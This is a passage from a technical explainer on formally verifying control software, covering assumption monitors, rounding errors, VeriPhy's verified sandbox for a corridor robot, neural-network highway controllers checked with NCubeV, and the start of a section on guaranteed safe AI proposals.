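A monitor that reports only "fits" or "does not fit" gives no reason to slow down before an alarm. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates the probability that a proof's assumptions hold. The method starts with a combination of assumptions that is sufficient for safety. Each assumption has its own monitor, calibrated on recorded data so that, for example, the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where the monitor reports 80% confidence. A formula then combines the monitors' confidence values into an overall estimate.

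The simplest formula multiplies the confidences. If confidence is 90% in a car's brakes and 80% in its obstacle detection, the product is 72%. This is exact if the two assumptions are independent and the monitors are calibrated. Without independence, the true value could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. The error bounds that Ruchkin and colleagues prove for these formulas cover only two assumptions, whereas the braking car's list has eleven.

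The system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to all hold. So if a monitor does not overestimate the probability that they all hold, its estimate is not too high for the probability of safety either.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural network controllers: an underpowered car that must climb a hill in time, and an underwater vehicle that must stay within sonar range of a pipeline. They verified both by computing reachable states rather than with dL. They then measured how often a randomly chosen moment from a safe case received higher confidence than one from an unsafe case. For the car, this happened 78% of the time with the product, compared with 70% and 67% with the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the figures were 82%, 80% and 66%, respectively.

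The confidence values were less reliable. When Ruchkin and colleagues grouped them into ten bands, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst band for both systems. More cautious calibration removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but hardly reduced it for the car. One of the car's monitors had become even more overconfident in predictions of 90% or above, where an operator would be most likely to rely on it. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such values as an early warning, not as the final judgment on safety. For a car in winter, falling confidence in the brakes could be a reason to slow down before the first braking test.

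Researchers have also updated confidence in a safety argument using Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory, both listed in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025). Dempster–Shafer theory can represent missing evidence separately from evidence against a claim. The paper finds that runtime safety arguments are generally only weakly linked to the results of design-time verification. *CUBICS* (2026) adds that runtime monitors typically do not quantify confidence in failure probabilities, and that even the context, such as whether it is raining, may be uncertain.

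Frequent checking also increases the number of false alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate that runs 36,000 times an hour raises 360 false alarms an hour on average. Anytime-valid tests instead limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, however often the software checks. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies them to barrier certificates, functions that mark out a region the system should not leave. An alarm triggers an intervention, and the new data can then help update the certificate and the controller. But a limit on false alarms does not limit how long the test takes to detect a real change, and the car on ice has only 2.3 s left after its first weak braking cycle.

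## Run the proved controller as code

The guard in the proof compares real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The computer in a car stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds those that do not fit. The guard that runs in the car therefore differs slightly from the guard in the proof, even if the brakes, sensors and road all match the model.

At 20 m/s the guard requires 42.814 m. Suppose the computer uses 16-bit floating-point numbers. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring numbers in this format are 1/32 apart, so the computer rounds both the required 42.814 m and a true distance of 42.80 m to 42.8125 m. The two results are equal, so the computer lets the car accelerate with 1.4 cm too little room, and the car can hit the obstacle at almost 0.4 m/s. This example rounds only the two final values, but a real program would also round at every step of the calculation.

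Integer arithmetic can produce larger errors. A signed 32-bit integer holds values up to 2,147,483,647. If the software stores speed in millimetres per second, 47 m/s (169 km/h) becomes 47,000, and its square, 2,209,000,000, is too large. On many processors the result silently wraps round to about −2.09 billion. The calculated braking distance is then negative too, so the guard permits acceleration however close the obstacle is.

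Using more bits sharply reduces rounding errors. For one controller, *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) gives a worst-case error of 0.146 with 16-bit numbers and 0.0000174 with 32-bit numbers. Such bounds hold only while the inputs stay within stated ranges, which engineers typically estimate from the design or simulations. These ranges belong on the assessor's list of assumptions.

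### True, false or unknown

Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. A comparison is true if it holds for all values in the two intervals, false if it holds for none, and otherwise unknown. Bohrer and colleagues give an example with whole-number bounds, where π lies between 3 and 4 and e between 2 and 3. With these bounds, π < e evaluates to false, π < e + 3 to true, and π < e + 1 to unknown, although π < e + 1 is true.

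Suppose the braking car's software stores distances in whole centimetres. The required 42.814 m becomes the interval from 42.81 to 42.82 m. A distance of 42.83 m passes the guard and one of 42.80 m fails it. A distance of 42.815 m falls in the same interval as the requirement, so the comparison is inconclusive. The software treats this as a failure and brakes, at worst a few millimetres earlier than necessary.

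The software has to treat unknown as a separate truth value whose negation is also unknown. If it recorded unknown as false, a "not" in the formula could turn that into true, and a doubtful condition would pass.

Numbers that are too large become infinite. At 47 m/s, the calculated braking distance is then infinite instead of negative, and the car brakes.

An alternative is to keep ordinary floating-point numbers and add a margin to the comparison. *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for a ground robot's collision check, whose formula resembles the car's guard with extra terms for a moving obstacle. The code may sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily, but it must not let the robot drive when the exact formula forbids it. For speeds up to 20 m/s and coordinates within 5 km of the origin, the paper bounds the rounding error of 64-bit numbers at 2 × 10⁻¹³ m on one side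 of the comparison and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ m on the other. The distance must therefore exceed the requirement by more than the sum, 1.11 × 10⁻¹² m, which is far less than the width of an atom.

Zaliva and colleagues prove in the theorem prover Coq that the generated code is never less cautious than the exact formula. However, the code is in an intermediate language, which an unverified compiler must still translate into machine code. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) handles rounding similarly, with a proof over the real numbers followed by explicit error bounds.

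A 3 cm error in a distance sensor is more than ten billion times larger than this margin. With 64-bit numbers, an assessor should usually worry less about rounding than about the sensor and its driver (the software that communicates with it).

### A corridor robot, from model to machine code

VeriPhy automates the whole route from a proved dL model to an executable program. Bohrer and colleagues demonstrate it with a robot that drives along a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. The controller sets the speed v directly, up to a maximum V, so the model has no acceleration and no braking distance:

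```
(
  (  ?(d ≥ TV);  v := *;  ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)
     ∪
     v := 0  );
  t := 0;
  { d' = −v, t' = 1  &  t ≤ T }
)*
```

With V = 25 cm/s and T = 0.22 s, the robot may drive if the obstacle is at least 5.5 cm away.

VeriPhy puts the untrusted controller inside a sandbox, a loop that checks every decision. In each cycle the sandbox asks the controller for a speed and applies the controller monitor, whose central condition is

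(d ≥ TV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0

If the result is false or unknown, the sandbox sets the speed to zero. It then sends the command to the motors, reads the sensors and applies the plant monitor:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(T − t⁺)

If this check is false or unknown, the program leaves the loop.

The proof passes through several provers:

| Stage | What is proved | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| dL model | The robot never passes the obstacle | KeYmaera X |
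| Sandbox, still with real numbers | The robot stays safe whatever speed the untrusted controller requests | KeYmaera X |
| Sandbox with 32-bit intervals | Every run matches a run with real numbers | Isabelle/HOL |
| Program in the language CakeML | The program follows the interval sandbox if the drivers meet their specification | HOL4 |
| Machine code for ARM or x64 processors | The compiled program behaves like the CakeML program | HOL4 |

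The third stage needs a different prover because its theorem concerns the meaning of dL formulas, which KeYmaera X cannot reason about. It uses Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose prover in which researchers had already defined dL. To transfer the safety theorem to Isabelle/HOL, KeYmaera X exports each step of its proof, and a separate program checks the steps using an algorithm that Bohrer and colleagues proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. The sandbox proofs have around 200,000 steps, and the program checks the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

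CakeML is a programming language whose compiler is proved correct in HOL4. Running the sandbox in CakeML has three possible outcomes. The program does nothing if the starting condition fails, it stops on request after a run that passed every check, or it reports a plant violation. The compiled machine code may also run out of memory and exit. The final theorem is that if the program stops on request, the robot is in a safe state.

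An assessor should also consider what happens to the robot when the program exits. If the motors keep following their last command, the robot will keep driving without a monitor after its program runs out of memory. The hardware therefore needs its own way to stop the motors.

VeriPhy has also produced sandboxes for a train controller and a vehicle that controls its acceleration. Bohrer and colleagues later called the corridor robot overly simplistic and applied VeriPhy to the simulated waypoint-following car. That car's safety proof required 279 manual interactions in KeYmaera X, but new controllers can reuse the proof. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, an overview of this research, mentions later work that uses games to support a wider range of models.

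Other tools verify only the final translation into code. CopilotVerifier, described in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), proves that generated C code matches a monitor written in the higher-level language Copilot. Its treatment of functions such as sine and cosine is limited, which could matter for monitors that check steering angles.

### Tests on a real robot

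Bohrer and colleagues ran the compiled sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small commercial robot with a Raspberry Pi and a laser distance sensor. The sensor detected obstacles about 94% of the time, and its readings were off by up to 3 cm. At its top speed of 25 cm/s, the robot needed about 2.5 cm to stop. A control cycle took 180 to 220 ms, mostly because the sensor's driver was written in Python, which is slow.

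The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. One controller drove at the chosen speed and stopped in time. A faulty controller jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode it about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped before reaching an obstacle that moved towards it, and followed one that moved away.

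The software measured time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, so multiplying a speed by a time gives a distance in the right unit without division or rounding. The initial 75 cm is 750,000 micrometres, which takes 20 of the 32 available bits, so precision was not a problem.

In simulation, the team also tested hostile obstacles and large sensor disturbances, which set off the plant monitor. According to the paper's text, the fallback then kept the robot safe, but the caption of the corresponding plot mentions collisions caused by the environment. The paper gives no false-alarm rate. The tests show that the sandbox runs fast enough on cheap hardware and does not prevent the robot from driving, but they provide little evidence about how often the model's assumptions fail.

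The plant monitor also gives little warning. After a full cycle of 0.22 s it requires only d⁺ ≥ 0, and after 0.18 s at top speed it requires d⁺ ≥ 1 cm. An obstacle could slide from 60 cm to 20 cm away within one cycle and still pass the check, although obstacles stand still in the model.

### Where the physical assumptions re-enter

The CakeML program interacts with the outside world through six external functions. They supply the constants, the sensor readings and the untrusted controller's decision, send commands to the motors, check whether to stop, and handle violations. About 150 lines of HOL4 specify how these functions should behave.

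The specification of the sensing function has a variable for the true state of the world and defines the function's return value as exactly that variable. On the robot, the function is a few lines of C that call the laser's driver. HOL4 can prove what follows if the driver returns the true distance, but it cannot check whether the laser points forwards, whether the reading is in micrometres, or how old the reading is. The proof therefore still depends on every sensor assumption an engineer would list for the model, now as an assumption about the driver.

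The model assumes that the robot stops at once, but the real robot needs 2.5 cm. Bohrer and colleagues built this margin into the sensed distance, so no proof checks whether it is large enough. If a heavier battery doubled the stopping distance, the margin would be too small, but this could easily go unnoticed because all the proofs would remain valid.

Verified drivers can close part of this gap. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) verifies a network card driver written in Pancake, a language that uses CakeML's verified compiler technology. Such a proof can rule out programming errors in the driver, but it has to assume how the device behaves.

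The final theorem also assumes **exact sensing**. Intervals can represent uncertain readings, but the VeriPhy proof turns each reading into an interval with identical ends, which treats the sensor as exactly right. The robot's sensor was not exact, and Bohrer and colleagues allowed a safety margin of about 3 cm for sensor and actuator errors. A reading that is 3 cm too high and a stopping distance of 2.5 cm add up to 5.5 cm, and no theorem relates these figures to the margin. The theorem doesn't allow for missed detections either. A sensor that misses 6% of readings at random misses one every three or four seconds.

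### What else remains trusted

**The untrusted controller must not be able to change the sandbox's memory.** Otherwise a programming error could overwrite the stored distance, and the monitor would check a dangerous speed against the wrong number and approve it. VeriPhy assumes this isolation without proving it. An assessor can ask whether the two programs run as separate processes, and who has checked the operating system that separates them.

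No proof shows that a cycle finishes within **the timing bound** T. VeriPhy clears unused memory in every cycle to make running times more predictable, and the plant monitor detects a late cycle, but only after it has ended. The simulations set T to 220 ms, the longest cycle observed, which leaves no margin for a longer one. At 25 cm/s, the guard may let a cycle start with only 5.5 cm of room, but the robot travels 7.5 cm if that cycle takes 0.3 s. The sandbox also waits for the untrusted controller's output, so no check runs if that controller hangs. An independent timer that stops the motors would cover this case.

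**The arithmetic solver** decides the algebraic statements left at the end of a dL proof. KeYmaera X sends them to Mathematica or Z3, according to Platzer, and VeriPhy's proof checker accepts the answers without checking them. This is a risk because such solvers are large programs and sometimes disagree. *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic* (2021) presents a solver with a correctness proof and reports 137 inconsistencies in other solvers. The verified solver solved 304 test problems, fewer than most of the established tools it was compared with. For a small model such as the braking car, an assessor can run the same statements through two independent solvers.

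**The prover cores** are the parts of the provers that check each proof step. KeYmaera X's core has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, while the cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL have about 12,000 lines and a long record of use. Researchers have proved the theory behind KeYmaera X sound in both Isabelle and Coq, as *KeYmaera X Verification* describes. A second program rechecks the robot's proof, so an error in KeYmaera X's core would matter only if the recheck also missed it.

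Bohrer and colleagues translated the proof checker's definitions by hand from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4, which had better tools for producing verified machine code. Their parser for the exported proof is unverified. As a safeguard, the checker prints the theorem it has checked so that a person can compare it with the intended one.

Some of these items are much more likely to fail than others. The prover cores have checked thousands of other proofs, whereas engineers write the drivers and measure the timing anew for each machine. An assessor with limited time should start with the drivers and the timing.

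### Continuous motion and simulated steps

The dL proof covers every instant of the continuous motion. A simulator calculates the motion in steps, which introduces an error that would remain even without rounding. This error matters when someone compares the proof with a simulation, but it does not affect the corridor robot's code, which evaluates a formula once per cycle and never solves a differential equation.

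The simplest method, forward Euler, moves the car at its old speed for a whole step and then reduces the speed. But a real braking car slows down during the step, so the simulated car travels too far. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs exactly 40 m to stop. With 10 steps a second, forward Euler moves the car 2 m in the first step, 1.95 m in the next and so on, for a total of 41 m. If the simulator reduces the speed before it moves the car, the first step is 1.95 m and the total is 39 m.

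The table shows what happens with an obstacle slightly beyond the true stopping distance and one slightly short of it:

| Method | Stopping distance | Obstacle at 40.5 m | Obstacle at 39.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact motion | 40 m | Stops in time | Crashes at 2.2 m/s |
| Forward Euler, 10 steps a second | 41 m | Crashes | Crashes |
| Forward Euler, 100 steps a second | 40.1 m | Stops in time | Crashes |
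| Speed updated first, 10 steps a second | 39 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |

With the obstacle at 40.5 m, forward Euler at 10 steps a second shows a false crash. An engineer might conclude that the theorem is wrong, although the starting condition holds and the car in the exact solution stops half a metre short of the obstacle. If the obstacle is at 39.5 m and the simulation updates speed before position, the simulated car stops in time when the exact one would crash. This error is more dangerous because it suggests that the starting condition is too cautious and that the car could safely brake later.

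An engineer should therefore work out how far the step error could shift the result before treating a disagreement between a proof and a simulation as evidence about the model. For a car that brakes steadily from speed v, both methods are off by vh/2, where h is the length of a step. At 20 m/s and 10 steps a second this is 1 m, so if the obstacle is between 39 and 41 m away, the step error alone could determine whether the simulated car crashes. If there is no formula for the error, the engineer can halve the step and run the simulation again. If the difference between the proof and the simulation also halves, it probably comes from the simulator. If it hardly changes, the simulated car and the model probably differ in some other way, such as in the brakes or the reaction time. Prebet and colleagues found several differences of this kind between their highway model and its simulator.

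The same rule applies to a log from a real car. Suppose an engineer calculates the stopping distance from a log with ten speed readings a second. A stop of exactly 40 m comes out as 41 m if each reading is used for the tenth of a second after it, and as 39 m if each is used for the tenth before it. Averaging neighbouring readings gives the correct 40 m because the car brakes at a constant rate.

A model monitor can raise false alarms for the same reason. In each braking step of the forward Euler simulation, the car travels 2.5 cm further than the exact equations predict. If the monitor's distance tolerance is smaller than that, the monitor rejects every braking step, even though the simulated brakes deliver exactly 5 m/s².

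## A worked check: a neural network driving on a highway

ABZ, a conference on formal methods, sets researchers a shared case study, which in 2025 was a self-driving car that must avoid collisions on a highway. The organisers supplied a written specification, a configuration of the open-source simulator highway-env and several trained neural networks. Prebet and colleagues proved a dL model of the specification safe, derived a monitor from the model and used the monitor to check two networks they had trained themselves. Both failed the check, although each had driven 1,000 simulated runs without a crash.

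### Two cars in one lane

The model contains two cars of equal length in a single lane. The network is to drive one of them, and the other may do anything within its physical limits. Both cars can brake at up to Bmax, accelerate at up to Amax and travel at up to V. In outline, the program is:

```
(
  the other car picks any acceleration from −Bmax to Amax;
  (  our controller runs  ∪  ?(it last ran less than T seconds ago)  );
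  a car that brakes at speed 0, or accelerates at speed V, gets acceleration 0;
  both cars move  &  speeds stay from 0 to V, and
                     our controller last ran at most T seconds ago
)*
```

The second line lets the reaction time vary, and the third fixes the problem that the earlier checks found with a stopped car. The evolution domain doesn't restrict the distance between the cars, so modelled time can continue through a crash, and the proof doesn't hold vacuously by ruling crashes out.

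Brake force varies too. Our car is sure to reach only Bmin under full braking, and in each cycle the true figure may lie anywhere from Bmin to Bmax. The proof therefore has to combine the weakest brakes on our car with the strongest on the car in front. Let g be the gap between the bumpers, v our speed and w the speed of the car in front. The starting condition is

g > v²/(2Bmin) − w²/(2Bmax)

which means that if both cars brake now, ours stops behind the other. It is enough to compare the stopping points. While both cars brake, the front one loses speed at least as fast as ours, so the gap may grow and then shrink, but it cannot shrink and then grow. Its smallest value is at the start or at the end.

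The theorem states that if the cars start apart and this condition holds, they never collide. An action with acceleration a needs extra room for the time until the next decision:

(a/Bmin + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)

This is the margin from the braking car's guard, with the chosen acceleration a in place of A. (A separate case covers a car that would stop before the cycle ends.)

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with Bmin = 4 m/s², Bmax = Amax = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s. Our car needs 50 m to stop and the other needs 40 m. Our car may brake at any gap above 10 m, hold its speed if the gap is above 30 m, and accelerate fully if it is above about 60.6 m.

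A second theorem covers the case where the other car approaches ours from behind. Our car then avoids a collision by accelerating, which works only if the other car never exceeds V. KeYmaera X checks each of the two proofs in under a minute, and LS-Lab (2025), the group that develops the prover, published the files needed to repeat the work. Neither theorem covers a car with traffic both ahead and behind, which might need to brake and accelerate at the same time.

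### Turning the monitor into a specification

The network has three outputs, for braking, holding speed and accelerating. The surrounding software carries out the command with the largest output and chooses the slower command in a tie. Prebet and colleagues wrote a controller model with these three outputs and proved that it refines the original model, so the safety theorem also applies to it. ModelPlex then produced a controller monitor. In the example, the monitor always accepts braking, accepts holding speed at distances above 30 m and accepts accelerating at distances above 60.6 m.

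A runtime monitor checks one decision at a time. The same formula can also check a network before it ever drives, if it holds for every input:

invariant(state) → monitor(state, network's output)

If so, the network picks a permitted action in every state of the invariant. The dL proof already shows that permitted actions preserve the invariant, so a car that starts inside it stays there, however long the journey. Checking the network therefore does not require analysing the motion again. States outside the invariant do not matter, because the car never reaches them.

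Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose controller sets the velocity directly and must keep the position p above zero. If the controller runs once a second and f(p) is the velocity it chooses, the specification is

p > 0 → p + f(p) > 0

A controller with f(p) = −p/2 satisfies the condition, but one with f(p) = −1 violates it when p is between 0 and 1, so that interval is a counterexample region.

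The highway monitor also refers to the clock and to the car's actual acceleration, which the network neither reads nor sets. Prebet and colleagues removed these variables and proved in KeYmaera X that the shorter specification is equivalent to the full one. The equivalence assumes that the surrounding software picks the largest output, turns it into the right acceleration and manages the clock correctly. An assessor should add those assumptions to the list, because the one about acceleration was false in the simulator.

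### How the verifier searches every state

This method and its verifier, NCubeV, date from 2024, when *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* introduced them. NCubeV handles networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which neurons are passing on their input, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Existing verifiers exploit this, but they accept only linear conditions, and a braking distance contains v². NCubeV gets around the restriction in three steps:

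1. It divides the inputs into parts and encloses each curved condition between straight-line bounds.
2. An existing verifier searches each part for regions where the network might break the specification.
3. Within such a region the network is a linear formula with few inputs, so an exact solver can test the original curved condition and discard false alarms.

If no region remains, the specification holds for every input. Otherwise, the output lists every counterexample region. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

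The 2024 paper applied NCubeV to eight networks that choose collision avoidance advice for aircraft, one for each previous piece of advice. The specification came from the ACAS X conditions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. For intruders in level flight, two networks met the specification, and the other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. Straight-line bounds alone had produced false counterexamples for one of the two, so its proof depended on the third step.

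### A brake command that can accelerate

Prebet and colleagues could not apply their theorem to the networks supplied with the case study. In the specification, the command "slower" makes the car brake. In the simulator's configuration, it lowers a target speed, and a second controller then adjusts the car's speed to match. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "slower" reduces the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. When they presented the work, Prebet and colleagues pointed out that "faster" can likewise make the car brake.

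The *Actions* page of the Farama Foundation's simulator documentation describes these commands as changes to a target speed, so this is not a programming error. The page also describes a setting in which commands control acceleration directly. Prebet and colleagues switched to that setting and trained new networks, so their results do not apply to the supplied networks.

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues kept the supplied networks and added a runtime enforcer, which commands "slower" whenever the gap falls below a safe distance. Their paper, *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, reports 210 crashes in 400 runs without the enforcer and one crash in 800 runs with it. Networks that the organisers had trained to crash caused 200 of the 210. The team also used a model checker to prove that the enforcer issues "slower" when the gap is too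 short, but the proof does not cover whether the car then slows down.

### The first network

The first network that Prebet and colleagues trained had two layers of 256 neurons. It drove 1,000 runs in the simulator's default traffic without a crash. That result would normally support an upper limit of about 0.3% on the crash rate in comparable runs. NCubeV then searched all states with two cars. After 3.6 hours it had found 14,917 counterexample regions.

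A counterexample does not always lead to a crash. In the example with both cars at 20 m/s, if the gap is 25 m and the network holds its speed, the state satisfies the invariant, but the monitor rejects the action because it requires a gap of at least 30 m. If the car in front now brakes at 5 m/s², ours continues at 20 m/s for a second, brakes at 4 m/s² and hits it at about 6.3 m/s. If the car in front keeps going at the same speed, the cars don't collide.

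To find actual crashes, Prebet and colleagues started simulations from representative states in the regions. They recorded 538 crashes in default traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them. They recorded 3,593 crashes when a lead car made an emergency stop.

They also repeated the 1,000 random runs with a braking lead car and with our car's brakes at their weakest. All runs began in the invariant, so a safe course of action existed in every one. The table gives the crash rate and the average reward, the simulator's score for good driving:

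| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0%, 17.63 | 0%, 16.72 | 0%, 17.63 |
| Braking lead car | 99.6%, 5.44 | 0%, 16.47 | 0%, 16.47 |

The monitor replaces a rejected command with braking. The shield, called justified speculative control, instead carries out the permitted command that the network ranks highest. The shielded car therefore held its speed in 6.3% of time steps, and the monitored car never did. In default traffic, the shield did not measurably reduce reward, while the monitor's extra braking reduced it by about 5%.

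The 0.3% limit failed so badly because runs with a braking lead car are not comparable to runs in default traffic. Prebet and colleagues trace the network's ignorance to three features of the simulator:

- Other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which its designers developed to study congestion. With it, cars in front rarely make emergency stops.
- Our car always brakes at full power, although the specification allows weaker brakes. In the example with a 25 m gap, braking at 5 m/s² instead of 4 would stop our car 5 m short of the other. A network trained with full braking power would never learn that holding its speed was a mistake.
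- Runs appear to start from only a small part of the permitted states.

### A better test score and a second failure

For the second network, Prebet and colleagues changed the training to address these problems. They drew 80% of starting states from the invariant and gave each surrounding car a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. They also fixed the brakes at 5 m/s² to simplify the task, and reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make it easier to verify.

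The new network drove 1,000 runs behind a braking lead car without a crash, but NCubeV found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with a braking lead car.

The two results are compatible. The random runs started from states that the simulator's generator produced, with traffic thinned out so that enough of those states fell within the invariant. They estimate how often the network crashes in that kind of traffic. NCubeV checked every permitted combination of positions and speeds, including those the generator would rarely produce, and its counterexamples show that the network is unsafe in some of them. The 2024 paper reports the same pattern for an airship's steering network, which performed very well on average but was unsafe in unlikely winds.

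The fall from 14,917 regions to 11,059 does not show that safety improved. The number of regions depends on how a network's neurons divide up the inputs, and one region may be far larger than another. The two searches also used different specifications, since the first covered two cars and the second covered two to five.

With the additional cars, NCubeV considered only states in which each car beyond the one directly in front is faster than the car behind it. Under this assumption, the car in front can brake to avoid hitting the traffic ahead. If it did hit another car, it could decelerate much faster than Bmax, and our car might have too little room to stop. Even if the second network had passed, its guarantee would not have covered such pile-ups.

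### Crashes that braking did not prevent

Prebet and colleagues checked whether an emergency stop would have prevented each of the second network's crashes, as the theorem implies it should. Even with the emergency stop, the car still crashed in 181 cases in default traffic and in 40 cases with a braking lead car.

The braking car crashed because the simulator's step error was large enough to turn a narrow stop into a collision. When Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, the braking car no longer crashed. The car driven by the network still crashed in almost all of these cases, so the step error hardly changes the result for the network. Even without these 221 cases, more than 98% of the recorded crashes would remain.

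The smaller time step settled the question because the written specification describes continuous motion, and smaller steps bring the simulator closer to it. A team with less confidence in its proof might have weakened the theorem to match the simulator, or added a safety margin without finding out why one was needed.

### A shield with a weaker check

Justified speculative control lifts its restrictions whenever the model monitor's check fails. In early experiments, the simulator's motion departed from the dL model so often that the restrictions would have been lifted in most states.

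Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced the model monitor with a simpler check of whether the current state lies in the invariant. Even this check sometimes failed only because the simulator produced speeds below 0 or above V. They widened the speed bounds so that these states would not switch off the shield.

The change kept the shield active but weakened the guarantee. Unlike the full model monitor, an invariant check does not compare the car's motion with the model, so it can detect a problem too late to prevent a crash, as in the earlier example of weak brakes.

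The remaining guarantee is conditional and covers a single cycle. If the state is in the invariant, the command passes the controller monitor and the next motion fits the model, then the next state is also in the invariant. The software checks the first two conditions but assumes the third, which early experiments showed was often false in this simulator. The proof also does not cover decisions made at speeds above V, because those speeds are outside the invariant that KeYmaera X verified.

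Prebet and colleagues describe the crashes as provably avoided, which is correct for the dL model. In the simulator, the absence of crashes is a test result, and 1,000 clean runs support only the usual upper limit of about 0.3% on the crash rate in similar runs. The monitored version is further limited because the team wrote it in Python without VeriPhy's verified compilation. To restore the full guarantee, they would have to add the simulator's deviations to the model as bounded disturbances and prove it safe again, or correct the simulator until its motion passed the original monitor.

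### Which side is wrong?

Throughout the study, Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and attributed every disagreement to the simulator. They acknowledge that this will not always be right. They give the example of the "slower" command, where they changed the simulator's setting to fit the model but could instead have built a new dL model of a car that follows a target speed. They justify their choice by citing the written specification, and note that other projects may not have one.

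The specification can decide what the simulator should do, but not what a real car does. The last column of the table gives a rough comparison:

| Feature | Specification and dL model | Simulator | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slower" | Brakes | Lowers a target speed | Depends on the installed software |
| Full braking | Anywhere from Bmin to Bmax | Always Bmax | Varies with road, tyres and load |
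| Car in front | May brake fully at any moment | Rarely brakes hard | Rarely brakes hard, but sometimes does |
| Speed | From 0 to V | Occasionally outside this range | Above V if V is the speed limit and someone breaks it |
| Motion | Continuous | In steps | Continuous |

The model is closer to reality than the simulator on braking power and motion. On speed, the simulator's error happens to resemble real traffic. If a car approaches from behind at more than V, the second safety theorem no longer applies, and an assessor should question the model. No one can judge how either the model or the simulator treats the "slower" command until someone chooses the software for an actual car.

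The study showed that, under the written specification, every controller within the proved envelope avoids collisions in the model, but neither trained network stays within that envelope. It did not produce a network that is proved safe. In the simulator, both networks crash from many states in which a safe action existed. Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks.

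### What a real car would add

Nobody in the study tested a real car. The network received the exact positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, while a network in a real car would depend on sensors. The model also lets acceleration change instantly. Comparing the model with a simulator that makes the same simplification will not expose it, even if the comparison finds many other mismatches.

Later work addresses some of these differences. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the network specification to bounded errors in sensing, calculation and actuation. For the simple car that sets its own velocity, with an error ε of up to δ, the condition becomes

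p ≥ 0 and −δ ≤ ε ≤ δ → p + T(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0

The network's command must now be safe for every error within the bound, and the envelope must leave room for those errors. Teuber and colleagues treat this as a game in which the controller picks a permitted action and an opponent then picks the error. If the opponent can always force a violation, no network can pass the check.

The cruise-control envelope from the 2024 paper failed this test because it relied on braking at exactly the maximum rate, so the slightest shortfall could break the guarantee. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved it safe again. They then verified a network with errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration command, which took 9.3 minutes instead of two. If a network chooses between separate commands, a tiny rounding error can change its choice when two outputs are nearly equal. The proof must show that either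 command would be safe in that case.

The highway model allows for variable braking, but it treats "hold speed" as an acceleration of exactly zero. On a downhill road, the car might instead gain 0.5 m/s every second. In the example with both cars at 20 m/s, the car would then need a gap of about 32.8 m, up from 30 m, before it may choose "hold speed", even if the slope had no effect on the brakes.

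## Judge claims that proofs can make advanced AI safe

Cars and robots are simple enough to describe with a few variables. Some AI researchers want the same kind of guarantee for systems that write software, design drugs or run power grids. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls these proposals guaranteed safe AI and gives them three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model or gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

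The table matches these parts, and two others that the proposal needs, with the braking car:

| Part | Braking car | AI agent working online |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The starting condition, the tests and the equations of motion | People, companies, computer networks and other AI systems |
| Safety specification | d ≥ 0 | "Never causes harm", or a narrower substitute |
| Verifier | KeYmaera X | A theorem prover, or a method that limits a probability |
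| System under control | Any controller within the envelope | A neural network with billions of parameters |
| Backup | Full braking | Depends on what the agent was doing |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three main parts by how much safety it would provide. On their 0 to 10 scale for verifiers, the proof about the braking car reaches 9 because it shows that failure has probability zero within the model, and arguably 10 because a person can read and check it. The specification, a handwritten rule about one distance, reaches only 3 out of 7.

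The car's world model is harder to grade. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers build by hand at level 4 or 5 out of 5, but the car's model fits better at level 3, which is for models that human experts have audited. Their definition of level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, which means that it allows every change those laws allow. This is the same requirement as model compliance, but with the laws of physics in place of the machine. Nobody can prove it for the equation v' = a, where a is the commanded acceleration, because real brakes take time to respond.

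### Where the match breaks

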